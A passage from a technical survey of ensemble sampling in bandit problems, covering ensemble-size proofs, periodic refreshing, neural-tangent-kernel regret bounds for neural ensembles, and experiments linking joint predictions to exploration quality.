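The proof must show that, at all times $\tau$ between $\lambda$ and $\lambda+T$, at least a tenth of the motions satisfy $B^j(\tau)\ge 0.05\sqrt\tau$. The constant 0.05 is twice the $1/40$ required for optimism, which leaves room for error in the last part of the proof. At any one time, about 48% of the motions satisfy the condition on average.

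1. The ratio $B^j(\tau)/\sqrt\tau$ changes little while $\tau$ grows by a small percentage. The proof therefore checks it on a grid of times, each 0.4% later than the one before. With $\lambda=80$ and $T=10{,}000$, this takes 1,210 intervals.
2. At each grid time, a motion has a 40% chance of being above a higher line, at about $0.25\sqrt\tau$. From there it has at least an even chance of staying above $0.05\sqrt\tau$ until the next grid time. On average, at least 20% of the motions do both.
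3. By a standard bound for independent trials, the share that does both falls below 10% with probability at most $e^{-m/40}$.
4. Adding up these probabilities over the grid gives at most $1{,}210\,e^{-m/40}$, which is below $\delta=1/10{,}000$ once $m$ is about 650.

For one direction, the required ensemble size hardly depends on the horizon $T$. The number of grid intervals grows like $\log T$, and the ensemble size depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows like $\log\log T$.

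There are infinitely many directions, so the proof checks a finite set and shows that every other direction is close enough to one in the set. If a member's scaled perturbation is at least $2/\nu$ in a checked direction, it is at least $1/\nu$ in all nearby ones.

The set must be very fine because the design matrix $V_t$ becomes lopsided. After 10,000 rounds, it can be about 126 times larger in one direction than in another, and a small turn of $u$ can then change the scaled perturbation a lot. The permitted spacing shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. In 30 dimensions, the proof must cover about $66{,}000^{30}$ directions. The logarithm of that number is 333, which multiplied by 40 gives about 13,300 members, compared with fewer than 700 for the rest of the argument. Nearly all of the $d\log T$ comes from covering directions.

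### Refreshing the ensemble

Hwang and Oh reduce this cost by redrawing the ensemble's perturbations before the design matrix has changed much. Let $\tau$ now be the round of the last refresh. The agent keeps its members as long as

$$V_t\preceq(1+\rho)\,V_\tau,$$

which means that $\|u\|_{V_t}^2$ has grown by a factor of at most $1+\rho$ in every direction $u$. As soon as some direction exceeds the limit, the agent sets

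$$S_t^j=V_t^{1/2}g^j$$

for every member, with fresh standard normal vectors $g^j$, and starts a new epoch. With $\rho=1$ and a design matrix at the last refresh that is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, eleven more pulls of $(1,0)$ would trigger a refresh, and so would two pulls of $(0,1)$.

A refresh discards only the old noise. The agent keeps $V_t$ and the ridge estimate, and draws each new member independently from the widened posterior given all the data observed so far.

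Refreshes are rare. Each one means that the determinant of $V_t$ has grown by a factor of more than $1+\rho$ since the last, and that determinant cannot exceed $(\lambda+T/d)^d$. The number of refreshes is therefore at most

$$\frac{d\log(1+T/(\lambda d))}{\log(1+\rho)},$$

or 71 for $d=30$, $T=10{,}000$, $\lambda=80$ and $\rho=1$.

Within an epoch, the Brownian clock advances by a factor of at most $1+\rho$, so 174 grid intervals are enough at any horizon. The covering also becomes coarser. Measured relative to $V_\tau$, the design matrix stretches no direction by more than $1+\rho$, so the spacing no longer shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The proof must hold in up to 72 epochs, but this adds only the logarithm of 72 to the count. The sufficient size is then of order

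$$d\log d+d\log\log T+\log\frac1\delta.$$

With $\delta=1/T$ the last term is still $\log T$, but the dimension no longer multiplies it.

Refreshing the ensemble in every round would turn the algorithm into Thompson sampling with a widened posterior, for which one member is enough. The theorem does not reflect this, since a smaller $\rho$ increases the number of epochs and leaves the required ensemble size about the same or slightly larger. With frequent refreshes, the algorithm probably needs far fewer members than the theorem requires.

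With refreshes, an agent that does not know the horizon $T$ no longer has to restart each time its estimate of $T$ doubles. It can draw the larger ensemble from the current design matrix and keep its data. In simulations by Hwang and Oh with 10 to 50 features, the agent that kept its data had regret close to that of an agent that knew $T$, while the agent that restarted had substantially higher regret.

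### The finite-action rate for ensembles

Refreshes also give ensembles the rate $d\sqrt{T\log K}$. Within an epoch, a member's perturbation consists of the fresh draw and the noise added since that draw. Hwang and Oh show that both parts behave almost as if the design matrix had stayed at $V_\tau$, with an error of order $\rho\sqrt d$. Up to other logarithmic factors, they choose $\rho$ of order $\sqrt{\log K/d}$, which reduces the error to order $\sqrt{\log K}$.

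The proof assumes that the actions offered in each round do not depend on what the agent has done. Without this assumption, an adversary who watched the agent could infer the directions of its perturbations and offer actions for which those perturbations are unusually large.

This rate omits logarithms that matter in small problems. The quantity that replaces $\sqrt d$ is the square root of a logarithm that includes $K$, $m$, $T$, $1/\delta$ and the number of epochs. For 100 actions, 30 features and 10,000 rounds, it is about 5.9, while $\sqrt{30}$ is about 5.5, so the replacement does not improve the bound. With 1,000 features, it is about 6, while $\sqrt{1000}$ is about 32.

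The following table compares the guarantees. It treats the failure probability $\delta$ as a constant.

| Method | Ensemble size (order) | Regret, up to logarithms | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janz and colleagues, with random signs | $d\log T$ | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$ | Any bounded set |
| Lee and Oh | $K\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | Fixed list of $K$ |
| Janz and colleagues, with Gaussian noise | $d\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | Any bounded set |
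| Hwang and Oh, with refreshes | $d\log d+d\log\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | Any bounded sets, which may change |
| The same, with smaller $\rho$ | $d\log d+d\log\log T$ | $d\sqrt{T\log K}$ | Lists of $K$, chosen in advance |
| Perturbed-history exploration | One new fit per round | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ or $d\sqrt{T\log K}$ | Any bounded set or lists of $K$ |
| Exact Thompson sampling, widened | One new draw per round | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ or $d\sqrt{T\log K}$ | Any bounded set or lists of $K$ |

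### A million members or 178

Hwang and Oh tested their algorithm on the unit ball with 30 features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=1/T$. They used $d\log(T/\delta)$, or 553, ensemble members without refreshes and $d\log d+d\log\log T+\log(1/\delta)$, or 178, with refreshes. Both sizes come from the theoretical formulas with every constant set to one. With the constant that Janz and colleagues proved, the same problem would require about 1.1 million members.

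Much of that gap comes from the factor of 2,000, which results from rounding up several terms to get a short formula. Putting the numbers directly into the condition inside the proof gives about 14,000 members, and the corresponding condition with refreshes gives about 11,400. The next table repeats the calculation for a longer horizon, with $\delta=1/T$ and, in the proofs' conditions, $\lambda=80$.

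| Rule for $d=30$ | 10,000 rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem without refreshes, $2000\,d\log(T/\delta)$ | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |
| Condition inside that proof | 14,000 | 20,600 |
| Condition inside the proof with refreshes | 11,400 | 12,000 |
| $d\log(T/\delta)$, as in the experiment | 553 | 1,106 |
| $d\log d+d\log\log T+\log(1/\delta)$, as in the experiment | 178 | 208 |

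At 10,000 rounds, refreshing reduces the ensemble size that the proofs require by about a fifth, compared with two thirds under the bare formulas. The saving grows with the horizon, reaching about 40% at 100 million rounds.

Even 11,400 members is probably far more than necessary. If the actions are fixed in advance and there are 60 independent Gaussian perturbations in 30 dimensions, the chance is exactly one half that all 60 are negative in some direction, so that no member could be optimistic there. With 178 perturbations the chance is negligible. A small multiple of $d$ is therefore enough to put at least one positive perturbation in every direction at any one moment. The proofs require a stronger condition, that a tenth of the members are optimistic at every moment, whatever the agent has done.

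The noise level is a larger obstacle than the ensemble size. With $\nu=40$ and $\lambda=80$, the agent widens the posterior by a factor of nearly 700 in this problem. If it has explored all directions equally by round 10,000, a typical member's perturbation has length about 185, while $\theta^*$ has length one, so the agent chooses directions almost at random. By a rough calculation, the perturbations would shrink to the length of $\theta^*$ only after about a billion rounds.

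The regret bound is equally far from practice. For 30 features and 10,000 rounds, it is about 700 million, although regret on the unit ball cannot exceed 20,000. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after roughly $10^{16}$ rounds. One reason is the factor $\nu/p$, which is $40/0.1=400$ in the proof. For a fresh Gaussian draw, the smallest possible factor is about 5.9, at $\nu\approx1.33$. The theorem therefore establishes how regret and ensemble size grow, but its constants don't help in choosing the number of members or the noise.

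### What the experiment measured

Hwang and Oh report that, over ten random seeds, the 178-member ensemble with refreshes had regret comparable to that of the 553-member ensemble without them. The smaller ensemble's total runtime for the 10,000 rounds was 0.180 seconds, about 31% less than the larger one's 0.259 seconds. The reduction was 10% with ten features and 37% with 50.

Runtime fell proportionally less than the number of members because much of the work does not depend on the ensemble. A straight line through the two timings for 30 features suggests that a run with no members would still take about 0.14 seconds. On the unit ball, finding a member's best action takes almost no time because the agent only rescales the member to length one.

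Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the tested one used $\lambda=1$ instead of at least 80 and checked the refresh condition only at widely spaced rounds, to avoid computing eigenvalues every round. The comparison also changes the ensemble size and the refreshes together, so an ensemble of 178 members without refreshes might have done just as well. In that case, the experiment would show that the old formula is too cautious at this horizon, not that refreshing helps.

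### The cost per round compared with Thompson sampling

In a linear bandit, exact Thompson sampling needs one Gaussian draw per round, which takes on the order of $d^2$ operations if the agent updates a square root of the design matrix incrementally. Janz and colleagues put the figure for an ensemble of $m$ members at $d^2+m\,d^{\omega-1}$, where multiplying two $d\times d$ matrices takes $d^\omega$ operations. Since the ensemble must have more than $d/2$ members to be safe when the action set is a ball, they conclude that ensemble sampling inherently needs more computation per round than exact Thompson sampling.

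That count includes computing every member's parameters in every round, but the agent uses only one member's parameters to act. It could add the new noise to each sum $S_t^j$, which takes $md$ operations, and multiply only the chosen member's sum by $V_t^{-1}$. With $m$ of order $d$, the total would then be of order $d^2$, the same as for Thompson sampling. The next table gives the approximate number of multiplications per round needed to generate the random part of the model with 30 features.

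| Method | Multiplications per round |
|---|---|
| Exact Thompson sampling | 900 |
| 178 members, computing only the chosen one | 6,200 |
| 553 members, computing only the chosen one | 17,500 |
| 553 members, computing all of them | 498,000 |
| Perturbed-history exploration, by round 10,000 | 301,000 |

The ensemble still takes several times more computation than exact sampling, which it only approximates. Hwang and Oh present their runtimes as the first evidence that ensembles can be a computationally efficient alternative to Thompson sampling. By this count, any such advantage in a linear bandit would depend on the implementation, for example on whether the Thompson sampling agent recomputes its matrix square root in every round. Janz and colleagues concede that ensembles have no clear advantage here, because Thompson sampling has a closed form, and they treat the linear bandit as a test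 of whether the method is sound.

Refreshing relies on the same closed form, and an agent that can draw $V_t^{1/2}g^j$ for a new ensemble can also draw it once per round for Thompson sampling. Without the closed form, the agent could get the same kind of refresh by refitting every member to all its past rewards with fresh noise. With 178 members and the maximum of 71 refreshes, that would take about 12,600 refits over 10,000 rounds, compared with 10,000 for perturbed-history exploration. The early refits would take less compute because the history is still short.

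## Regret bounds for ensembles of neural networks

The proofs for linear ensembles rely on an explicit formula for each member's parameters, but trained neural networks have no such formula. Regret proofs for neural ensembles therefore approximate the network by a linear model. The approximation is accurate when the network is extremely wide and its weights stay close to their starting values.

### Wide networks as linear models

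Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network's predicted reward for action $x$, and let $\theta_0$ be its starting weights. For weights near $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle g(x),\theta-\theta_0\rangle,\qquad g(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

Each entry of the gradient $g(x)$ is the rate at which the prediction changes when one weight moves. The gradient does not depend on the training data, so it acts as a fixed feature vector, with $\theta-\theta_0$ as the unknown parameter of a linear bandit. In a wider network, more weights contribute to each prediction, so each weight has to move less to fit the data and the linear approximation improves.

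The inner product of $g(x)$ and $g(x')$, divided by the width $N$, is the neural tangent kernel of the two actions. It measures how much training on one action changes the prediction for the other. The kernel converges to a fixed function as the width goes to infinity, and in that limit it stays constant during training (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020, *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*).

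The linear regret bounds are useless if $d$ is the number of entries in $g(x)$. A network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 12,100 weights. With that many features, even the rate $d\sqrt T$ gives 1.2 million after 10,000 rounds, although regret cannot exceed 20,000 when mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) therefore replaces the number of weights with an effective dimension.

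### The effective dimension

For a fixed list of $K$ actions, let $H$ be the $K\times K$ matrix of their kernel values. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, define the effective dimension as

$$\tilde d=\frac{\log\det(I+TH/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving the weights away from $\theta_0$. Each eigenvalue of $H$ adds to the numerator, and eigenvalues near zero add almost nothing. Take 50 actions, each with a kernel value of 1 with itself, $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 rounds. If the actions are unrelated, $\tilde d$ is about 35. If they form five groups of ten nearly identical actions, it is about 4.4.

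*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition to prove a regret bound of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for Thompson sampling with a neural network. In each round, the agent trains the network on all the rewards so far and then draws a reward for each action from a Gaussian centered on the network's prediction. The variance comes from a design matrix of gradients, as in linear Thompson sampling. An ensemble does not need this matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight and would therefore have 146 million entries for the network above.

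### Generalized linear models

Sun and colleagues first extend ensemble sampling to a simpler nonlinear problem, the generalized linear bandit. The mean reward is $\mu(\langle x,\theta^*\rangle)$, where $\mu$ is a known increasing function. If the reward is a click, for example, $\mu$ can be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Each member of the ensemble adds its own Gaussian noise to every observed reward, as in the linear case. It then fits its parameters by maximizing a penalized likelihood of the perturbed rewards, with a random initial term that acts as a random starting point. In the experiments, the agent does this by gradient descent.

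Because $\mu$ is curved, what a reward reveals about $\theta^*$ depends on the slope of $\mu$ at a point the agent does not know. The agent therefore begins with a warm-up of order $d^4(\log T)^3$ rounds, in which it picks actions that reduce its uncertainty in every direction. With high probability, regret is then of order

$$d^{3/2}\sqrt T+d^4$$

up to logarithms. The warm-up causes the $d^4$ term, which the current version of the paper states consistently in its abstract, theorem and conclusion. With 20 features, this term is 160,000, and it remains the larger of the two until $T=d^5$, or 3.2 million rounds. The experiments used a warm-up of 500 rounds.

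An ensemble size of order $K\log T$ or $d\log T$, whichever is smaller, suffices. The $d\log T$ bound comes from the Brownian-motion argument of Janz and colleagues, who had left open whether their method would work in nonlinear settings. It works here because the members' Brownian motions still share one clock.

The theorem assumes that the slope of $\mu$ stays above some positive constant everywhere. The logistic function, which Sun and colleagues use in their experiments, meets this assumption only on a bounded range, because its slope falls from 0.25 at zero to 0.007 at 5 and keeps falling toward zero.

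### The neural ensemble

For neural networks, member $j$ uses gradient descent to minimize

$$\frac12\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(f(X_s;\theta)-Y_s-Z_s^j\right)^2+\frac{\lambda N}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $Z_s^j$ is the noise that the member added to the reward in round $s$. All members start from the same weights $\theta_0$, chosen so that the untrained network predicts zero for every action. The members therefore differ only through the noise in their rewards, whereas Lu and Van Roy's members also had random starting points.

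Without random starting points, the ensemble members' predictions vary too little for actions with little data. For example, suppose that $\lambda=1$ and that an action is unrelated to the others and has a kernel value of 1 with itself. After $n$ pulls of that action, the variance of the members' predictions is $n/(n+1)$ times that of a posterior with the same noise level. This ratio is 0 before the first pull, 0.5 after one pull and 0.9 after nine.

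The agent therefore pulls every action once before it starts. The theorem also multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{(\lambda+c)/c}$, where $c$ measures how well these pulls cover the gradient directions. In the example $c=1$, so the variance doubles, which exactly offsets the missing half after the first pull.

Sun and colleagues prove that an ensemble of order $K\log T$ networks has regret of order $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. They attribute the extra factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, compared with Neural Thompson Sampling, to the reuse of old noise. It is not known whether a better proof could remove this factor.

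Replacing $K$ with a dimension in the ensemble size would require a new argument. The theorem assumes that the tangent kernel matrix is invertible, so the gradients of the $K$ actions span $K$ dimensions. The argument that gives $d\log T$ for linear models would therefore give $K\log T$ again, even when the effective dimension is much smaller.

### Running without a known horizon

The ensemble size, the noise and the network width all depend on the horizon $T$. An agent that does not know $T$ can restart repeatedly with longer horizons, as in the linear case. Sun and colleagues multiply the horizon by about 2.6 at each restart, so an agent that begins with 100 rounds restarts after rounds 100, 261, 685, 1,794 and 4,697 of a 10,000-round run. Restarting this way multiplies the regret bound by 3.3.

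In the generalized linear case, the agent can keep its data and redraw all the noise, which reduces the factor to 1.78. Sun and colleagues do not extend this to neural networks, because a longer horizon requires a wider network, which the agent has to train from scratch.

### How far the theorem is from practice

The theorem requires a width $N$ with

$$\frac{N}{(\log N)^3}\ge C\,\frac{T^7L^{18}(\lambda+LT)^6}{\lambda^8},$$

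where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is an unstated constant. Two further conditions are weaker in the cases considered here. With three layers, $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 rounds, the right side is about $3\times10^{63}$ if $C=1$, and the network must be about $10^{70}$ units wide. Even for 100 rounds, the width is about $3\times10^{43}$.

The required width is so large because the bound on the linearization error shrinks only like $N^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times the width. By the same formula, the stated width keeps the error in each round from growing with $T$ but does not make it shrink. Keeping the total error over all rounds bounded would take a width of order $T^{19}$, or about $10^{94}$ in this example.

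The next table compares the theorem with the experiments for 50 actions and 10,000 rounds. It assumes a failure probability of $1/T$ and an effective dimension of ten for the noise.

| Quantity | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each layer | about $10^{70}$ | 20 |
| Ensemble members | 1.4 million | 10 |
| Standard deviation of added noise | at least 4.8 | 0.1 |

Sun and colleagues call the width condition highly conservative, and they found little benefit in their tests from widening the networks further. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the same condition, but they used a width of about 100. They attribute the gap to the limits of current tangent kernel theory.

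### When the regret bound says nothing

Suppose that a network of the required width existed. With a fixed list of actions, the agent could also ignore the network and treat the actions as separate arms. Exact Thompson sampling then has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms, whatever the reward function looks like. The neural bound is lower only if

$$\tilde d^{3/2}<\sqrt K,\quad\text{or}\quad \tilde d<K^{1/3}.$$

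Ignoring constants and logarithms, the neural bound for 50 actions is lower than the bound for separate arms only if the effective dimension is below 3.7. In the example with five groups of similar actions, the effective dimension is 4.4, so the neural bound after 10,000 rounds is about 920, compared with 707 for separate arms. With 1,000 actions, the neural bound would be lower for effective dimensions below ten.

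A network is more useful when the agent sees new actions in every round, since it then cannot learn about each action separately. But in that case the effective dimension can grow with $T$. The kernel matrix now has $TK$ rows, one for each action in each round, and Zhang and colleagues assume that its eigenvalues are all at least some $\lambda_0>0$. With their definition, which has $H$ in place of $TH$, this implies

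$$\tilde d\ge\frac{TK\log(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

With ten actions per round, 10,000 rounds, $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda_0=0.1$, the effective dimension $\tilde d$ is at least 828. The bound $\tilde d\sqrt T$ is then at least about 83,000, more than four times the largest possible regret. If $\lambda_0$ shrinks as the actions get closer together, $\tilde d$ may grow more slowly, but the bound is at least $T$ whenever $\tilde d$ is at least $\sqrt T$. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) reports that the bounds for Neural Thompson Sampling and its upper-confidence-bound counterpart are linear in $T$ in the worst case.

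The agent's regret can be sublinear even when the upper bound is linear, and the effective dimension $\tilde d$ stays small if the actions lie near a low-dimensional subspace of the kernel's function space. Sun and colleagues fix the list of actions, which keeps $\tilde d$ bounded as $T$ grows. Their guarantee therefore does not cover problems in which the available actions keep changing, such as recommendation systems.

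None of these bounds covers networks that learn features. The proofs treat each action's gradient as fixed at its starting value, so training only reweights a fixed set of random features. In a network of ordinary width, training also changes the hidden layers, and the gradients change with them, so a design matrix built from earlier gradients no longer measures what the agent has learned. Two actions that looked unrelated at the start may become nearly equivalent, or the reverse.

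### Experiments with small ensembles

Sun and colleagues tested their neural ensemble on two synthetic problems with 50 actions, 20 features and 10,000 rounds. The reward falls with the distance to a hidden point in the first problem and is a quadratic function of the features in the second. The following table gives average regret over 50 runs.

| Method | Distance | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ensemble | 627 | 1,050 |
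| Neural Thompson Sampling | 926 | 1,152 |
| Neural upper confidence bound | 1,270 | 1,174 |

On the quadratic problem, regret was 1,075 with ten ensemble members, 1,026 with 200 and 1,018 with 10,000. Most of this 5% improvement could be due to chance, because the neural ensemble's regret was 1,050 and 1,021 in other comparisons with apparently the same settings. In a linear bandit with 200 actions and 100 features, an ensemble of ten had a regret of 434, compared with 477 for linear Thompson sampling. The lower bound for ensembles smaller than the dimension does not apply to this bandit, because it is for an action set that is the unit ball, not a finite list.

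The noise added to each member's rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the rewards' own noise, so the members varied much less than posterior draws would. In the two-armed examples, such narrow sampling had low regret in most runs and very large regret in a few, so 50 runs of 10,000 rounds may miss the worst cases. In Sun and colleagues' sensitivity tests on a logistic bandit, regret grew quickly when they reduced the added noise much further. It also grew faster and varied more between runs with five members instead of ten.

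The neural ensemble's regret was similar to or lower than that of the other neural methods on four standard classification datasets (Shuttle, Mushroom, Adult and Covertype), which have two or seven actions and 9 to 54 features. Each round of a classification task brings a new item, so the theorem for fixed actions does not cover these results.

The ensemble also chose actions much faster than Neural Thompson Sampling, which computes an uncertainty for every action. It updated its models faster than an agent that redraws all its noise in every round. However, Sun and colleagues trained the members in parallel, so these times understate the total computation.

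### Sharing one network between the members

In Ensemble++, the method of Li and colleagues, the members share most of their weights. One network computes features $h(x;w)$, and each member $j$ adds only a trainable vector $\theta_j$ and a fixed random vector $\bar\theta_j$ on top of it. The predicted reward is

$$\left\langle h(x;w),\; b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\zeta_j(\theta_j+\bar\theta_j)\right\rangle,$$

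where $b$ is a shared vector of weights and the agent draws new random numbers $\zeta_j$ in every round. If the network computes 64 features, an extra member adds only 64 trainable numbers. The agent takes a fixed number of gradient steps per round on a limited store of recent data, so its work per round does not grow with time.

Li and colleagues prove that an ensemble of order $d\log T$ is enough for linear bandits, where the features never change, and leave better theory for the neural version to future work. The linear theorem also has large constants, requiring about 297,000 members for 50 features and 10,000 rounds with a standard prior and a failure probability of $1/T$. But in their linear experiment with 50 features and 10,000 actions, eight members nearly matched Thompson sampling. The ensemble size needed to come within 0.02 of Thompson sampling's regret per round grew roughly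 in proportion to $d$ and hardly depended on the number of actions, as the theorem predicts.

The evidence for the neural version is experimental. In one test, the agent used the language model GPT-2 to decide whether to publish or block online posts. Publishing earned a reward of 1 for a harmless post and −0.5 for hate speech, and blocking always earned 0.5. The agent could learn about a post only by publishing it, so an agent that became too cautious early on would stop learning. Ensemble++ did 5% better than an ensemble with separate members.

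### What a trained deep ensemble samples from

Many practitioners use a simpler method, the deep ensemble. They start several networks from different random weights, train them on the same data without adding noise, and treat the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. For very wide networks, this spread can be interpreted using the tangent kernel.

Let $f_0$ be a network's random function before training and $\Theta$ the tangent kernel. If the training data consist of a single action $x_1$ with reward $y$, the fully trained network predicts

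$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\left(y-f_0(x_1)\right).$$

This formula would give a posterior draw if the tangent kernel $\Theta$ were proportional to the covariance of $f_0$. But that covariance, $k_0$, reflects only the weights in the last layer, while $\Theta$ also includes the effect of training the earlier layers. A trained deep ensemble therefore cannot be interpreted as a set of posterior draws, even with infinitely wide networks.

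One can calculate the difference by hand for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Suppose $x$ and $x_1$ are unit vectors 45 degrees apart.

| Distribution of the prediction for $x$ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained deep ensemble | $0.64y$ | 0.66 |
| Posterior with prior covariance $k_0$ | $0.76y$ | 0.66 |
| Posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$ | $0.64y$ | 1.08 |

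The ensemble has the same mean as one posterior and nearly the same variance as the other. He and colleagues prove that, for any training data, its variance lies between those of the two posteriors. An agent that explored with a deep ensemble would therefore try uncertain actions less often than one that sampled from the posterior based on $\Theta$. This result does not settle which prior suits a given problem, and He and colleagues note that wider uncertainty does not always help.

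Adding a fixed random function to each network before training supplies the variance missing from $f_0$. Each infinitely wide trained network is then an exact draw from the posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$. If the rewards are noisy, each network also needs noise added to its training rewards and a penalty for moving its weights away from their starting values, as in ensemble sampling.

When trained on handwritten digits, the corrected ensembles were much less confident than ordinary deep ensembles about images of letters. Their error rate was more than 15% lower among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, but about 0.2% higher on digits. On a harder task with color photographs and house numbers, the correction did not clearly change these confidence results.

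The result of He et al. also requires data that do not depend on the ensemble, so it fails in a bandit for the same reason as in the linear case, however wide the networks are.

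## What makes a neural ensemble explore well in experiments

The regret theorems for neural ensembles cover only networks far wider than any used in practice, so a designer with an ordinary network has to rely on experiments. In these experiments, an agent's accuracy on single inputs predicts its regret poorly, and the quality of its joint predictions, meaning the probabilities it assigns to several outcomes together, predicts regret better.

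### Same marginal predictions, different exploration

A marginal prediction covers a single outcome for a single input. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows why marginal predictions are not enough, using a small bandit with $K$ arms and rewards of 0 or 1. Every arm but the last gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of one half. The last arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The marginal prediction for the next reward is 50% for every arm, but the joint prediction for two pulls of the last arm differs from that for two pulls of any other arm.

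| Arm | Both pulls pay | Exactly one pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the first $K-1$ | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| The last | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A single pull of the last arm reveals its mean. Exact Thompson sampling draws a mean of 1 for this arm half of the time, so it first tries the arm in round two on average. An agent that has only the marginal predictions can't tell the arms apart. If it picks at random, it first tries the last arm in round $K$ on average. With 100 arms and a last arm whose mean is 1, the expected regret before the first pull of that arm is 0.5 for Thompson sampling and 49.5 for random picking.

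An ensemble represents this difference through disagreement between its members. If member $j$ gives probability $p_j$ to a reward, the ensemble's probability that two pulls both pay is

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p_j^2=\bar p^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(p_j),$$

where $\bar p$ is the members' average. A single network that predicts 0.5 gives two rewards a probability of 0.25. Two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average but give two rewards a probability of 0.41.

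Joint predictions also cover different inputs. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One pair has a film for each type, which that type almost certainly likes and the other type never does. A second pair also has a film for each type, but that type likes it with probability 0.73 and the other type with probability 0.5. Each film in the second pair has a higher marginal probability of being liked, 0.62 against 0.5, but a user who gets both has a 13.5% chance of liking neither. The first pair almost certainly includes a film the user likes.

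### A regret bound from joint predictions

Wen and colleagues also prove a regret bound for an agent that can simulate rewards. In each round, the agent does the following.

1. It simulates $\tau$ rewards for every arm from its joint predictive distribution.
2. It applies Bayes' rule to the prior as if the simulated rewards were its only data, and draws the arms' means from the result.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest mean and updates its model with the real reward.

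Suppose that the expected KL divergence between the exact posterior's joint predictions and the agent's is at most $\epsilon$ in every round. For rewards of 0 or 1 and any prior,

$$BR(T)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\log K}+\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\right)T.$$

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The term with $\tau$ arises because a finite number of simulated rewards does not fully identify the best arm, and the last term accounts for the regret added by inaccurate predictions.

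With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, $\tau$ must be at least 500,000 and $\epsilon$ at most 0.00005 for the other two terms to add no more than 100 each to the 339 calculated earlier. If $\tau$ is 50 or less, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. The theorem therefore shows that accurate joint predictions are enough for low regret, but it doesn't give a practical target for accuracy. The bound's last term is linear in $T$, as expected, since Phan and colleagues' over-exploring sampler has linear regret when its error, measured by the KL divergence in the same direction, is constant.

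Joint prediction error has two practical advantages over a divergence between distributions of models. It stays finite for an ensemble, whose divergence from a continuous posterior is infinite. It also lets a designer compare agents on held-out data without computing the exact posterior, because an agent's average negative log-probability of the observed outcomes equals its KL error plus a constant that is the same for every agent.

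### Tests with random neural networks

An earlier benchmark, *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), compared approximate posteriors by measuring the regret of Thompson sampling with each one on a range of contextual bandits. Many methods that worked well in supervised learning did poorly when used to choose actions. Poor joint predictions are one possible explanation, but the benchmark did not measure them.

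*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measured both. Its benchmark generates classification problems from random networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each problem has two input features, two classes and between 1 and 1,000 training points. Since the generating network is known, the benchmark can compare an agent's predictions with the true probabilities. The next table gives each method's average KL error after tuning.

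| Method | Error on one input | Joint error on ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (generates network weights from a random vector) | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The marginal errors are nearly equal, but the ensemble with prior functions has 26% lower joint error than a single network. A plain deep ensemble has almost no advantage over a single network. Langevin sampling is the most accurate method but takes orders of magnitude more computation. The setup somewhat favored the ensemble with prior functions, because its prior functions came from the same random process as the problems.

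Osband and colleagues then used six of the methods for Thompson sampling, leaving out Langevin sampling because it requires too much computation. The largest bandit had 1,000 actions with 50 features and rewards of 0 or 1, and ran for 50,000 rounds. Across runs with different random seeds, total regret correlated strongly with joint error on the two-feature classification problems but not significantly with marginal error. The same held for bandits with 2 and 10 features. The rankings of the methods by joint error and by regret also changed little when the generating networks had other activation functions or between 5 and 100 hidden units.

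This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because four of the six methods have nearly the same joint error and the two with lower errors both use prior functions. It may mostly reflect the benefit of prior functions, which could also reduce regret in ways other than lowering joint error.

Joint predictions take more care to measure in high dimensions. Chaoqi Wang, Sun and Grosse argued in 2021 that joint scores add little to marginal ones in practice. One reason is that ten random inputs with many features are usually almost unrelated, so learning the outcome for one hardly changes the prediction for another. Later tests therefore draw all ten from just two random inputs, so that inputs repeat.

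### Prior functions and bootstrapping

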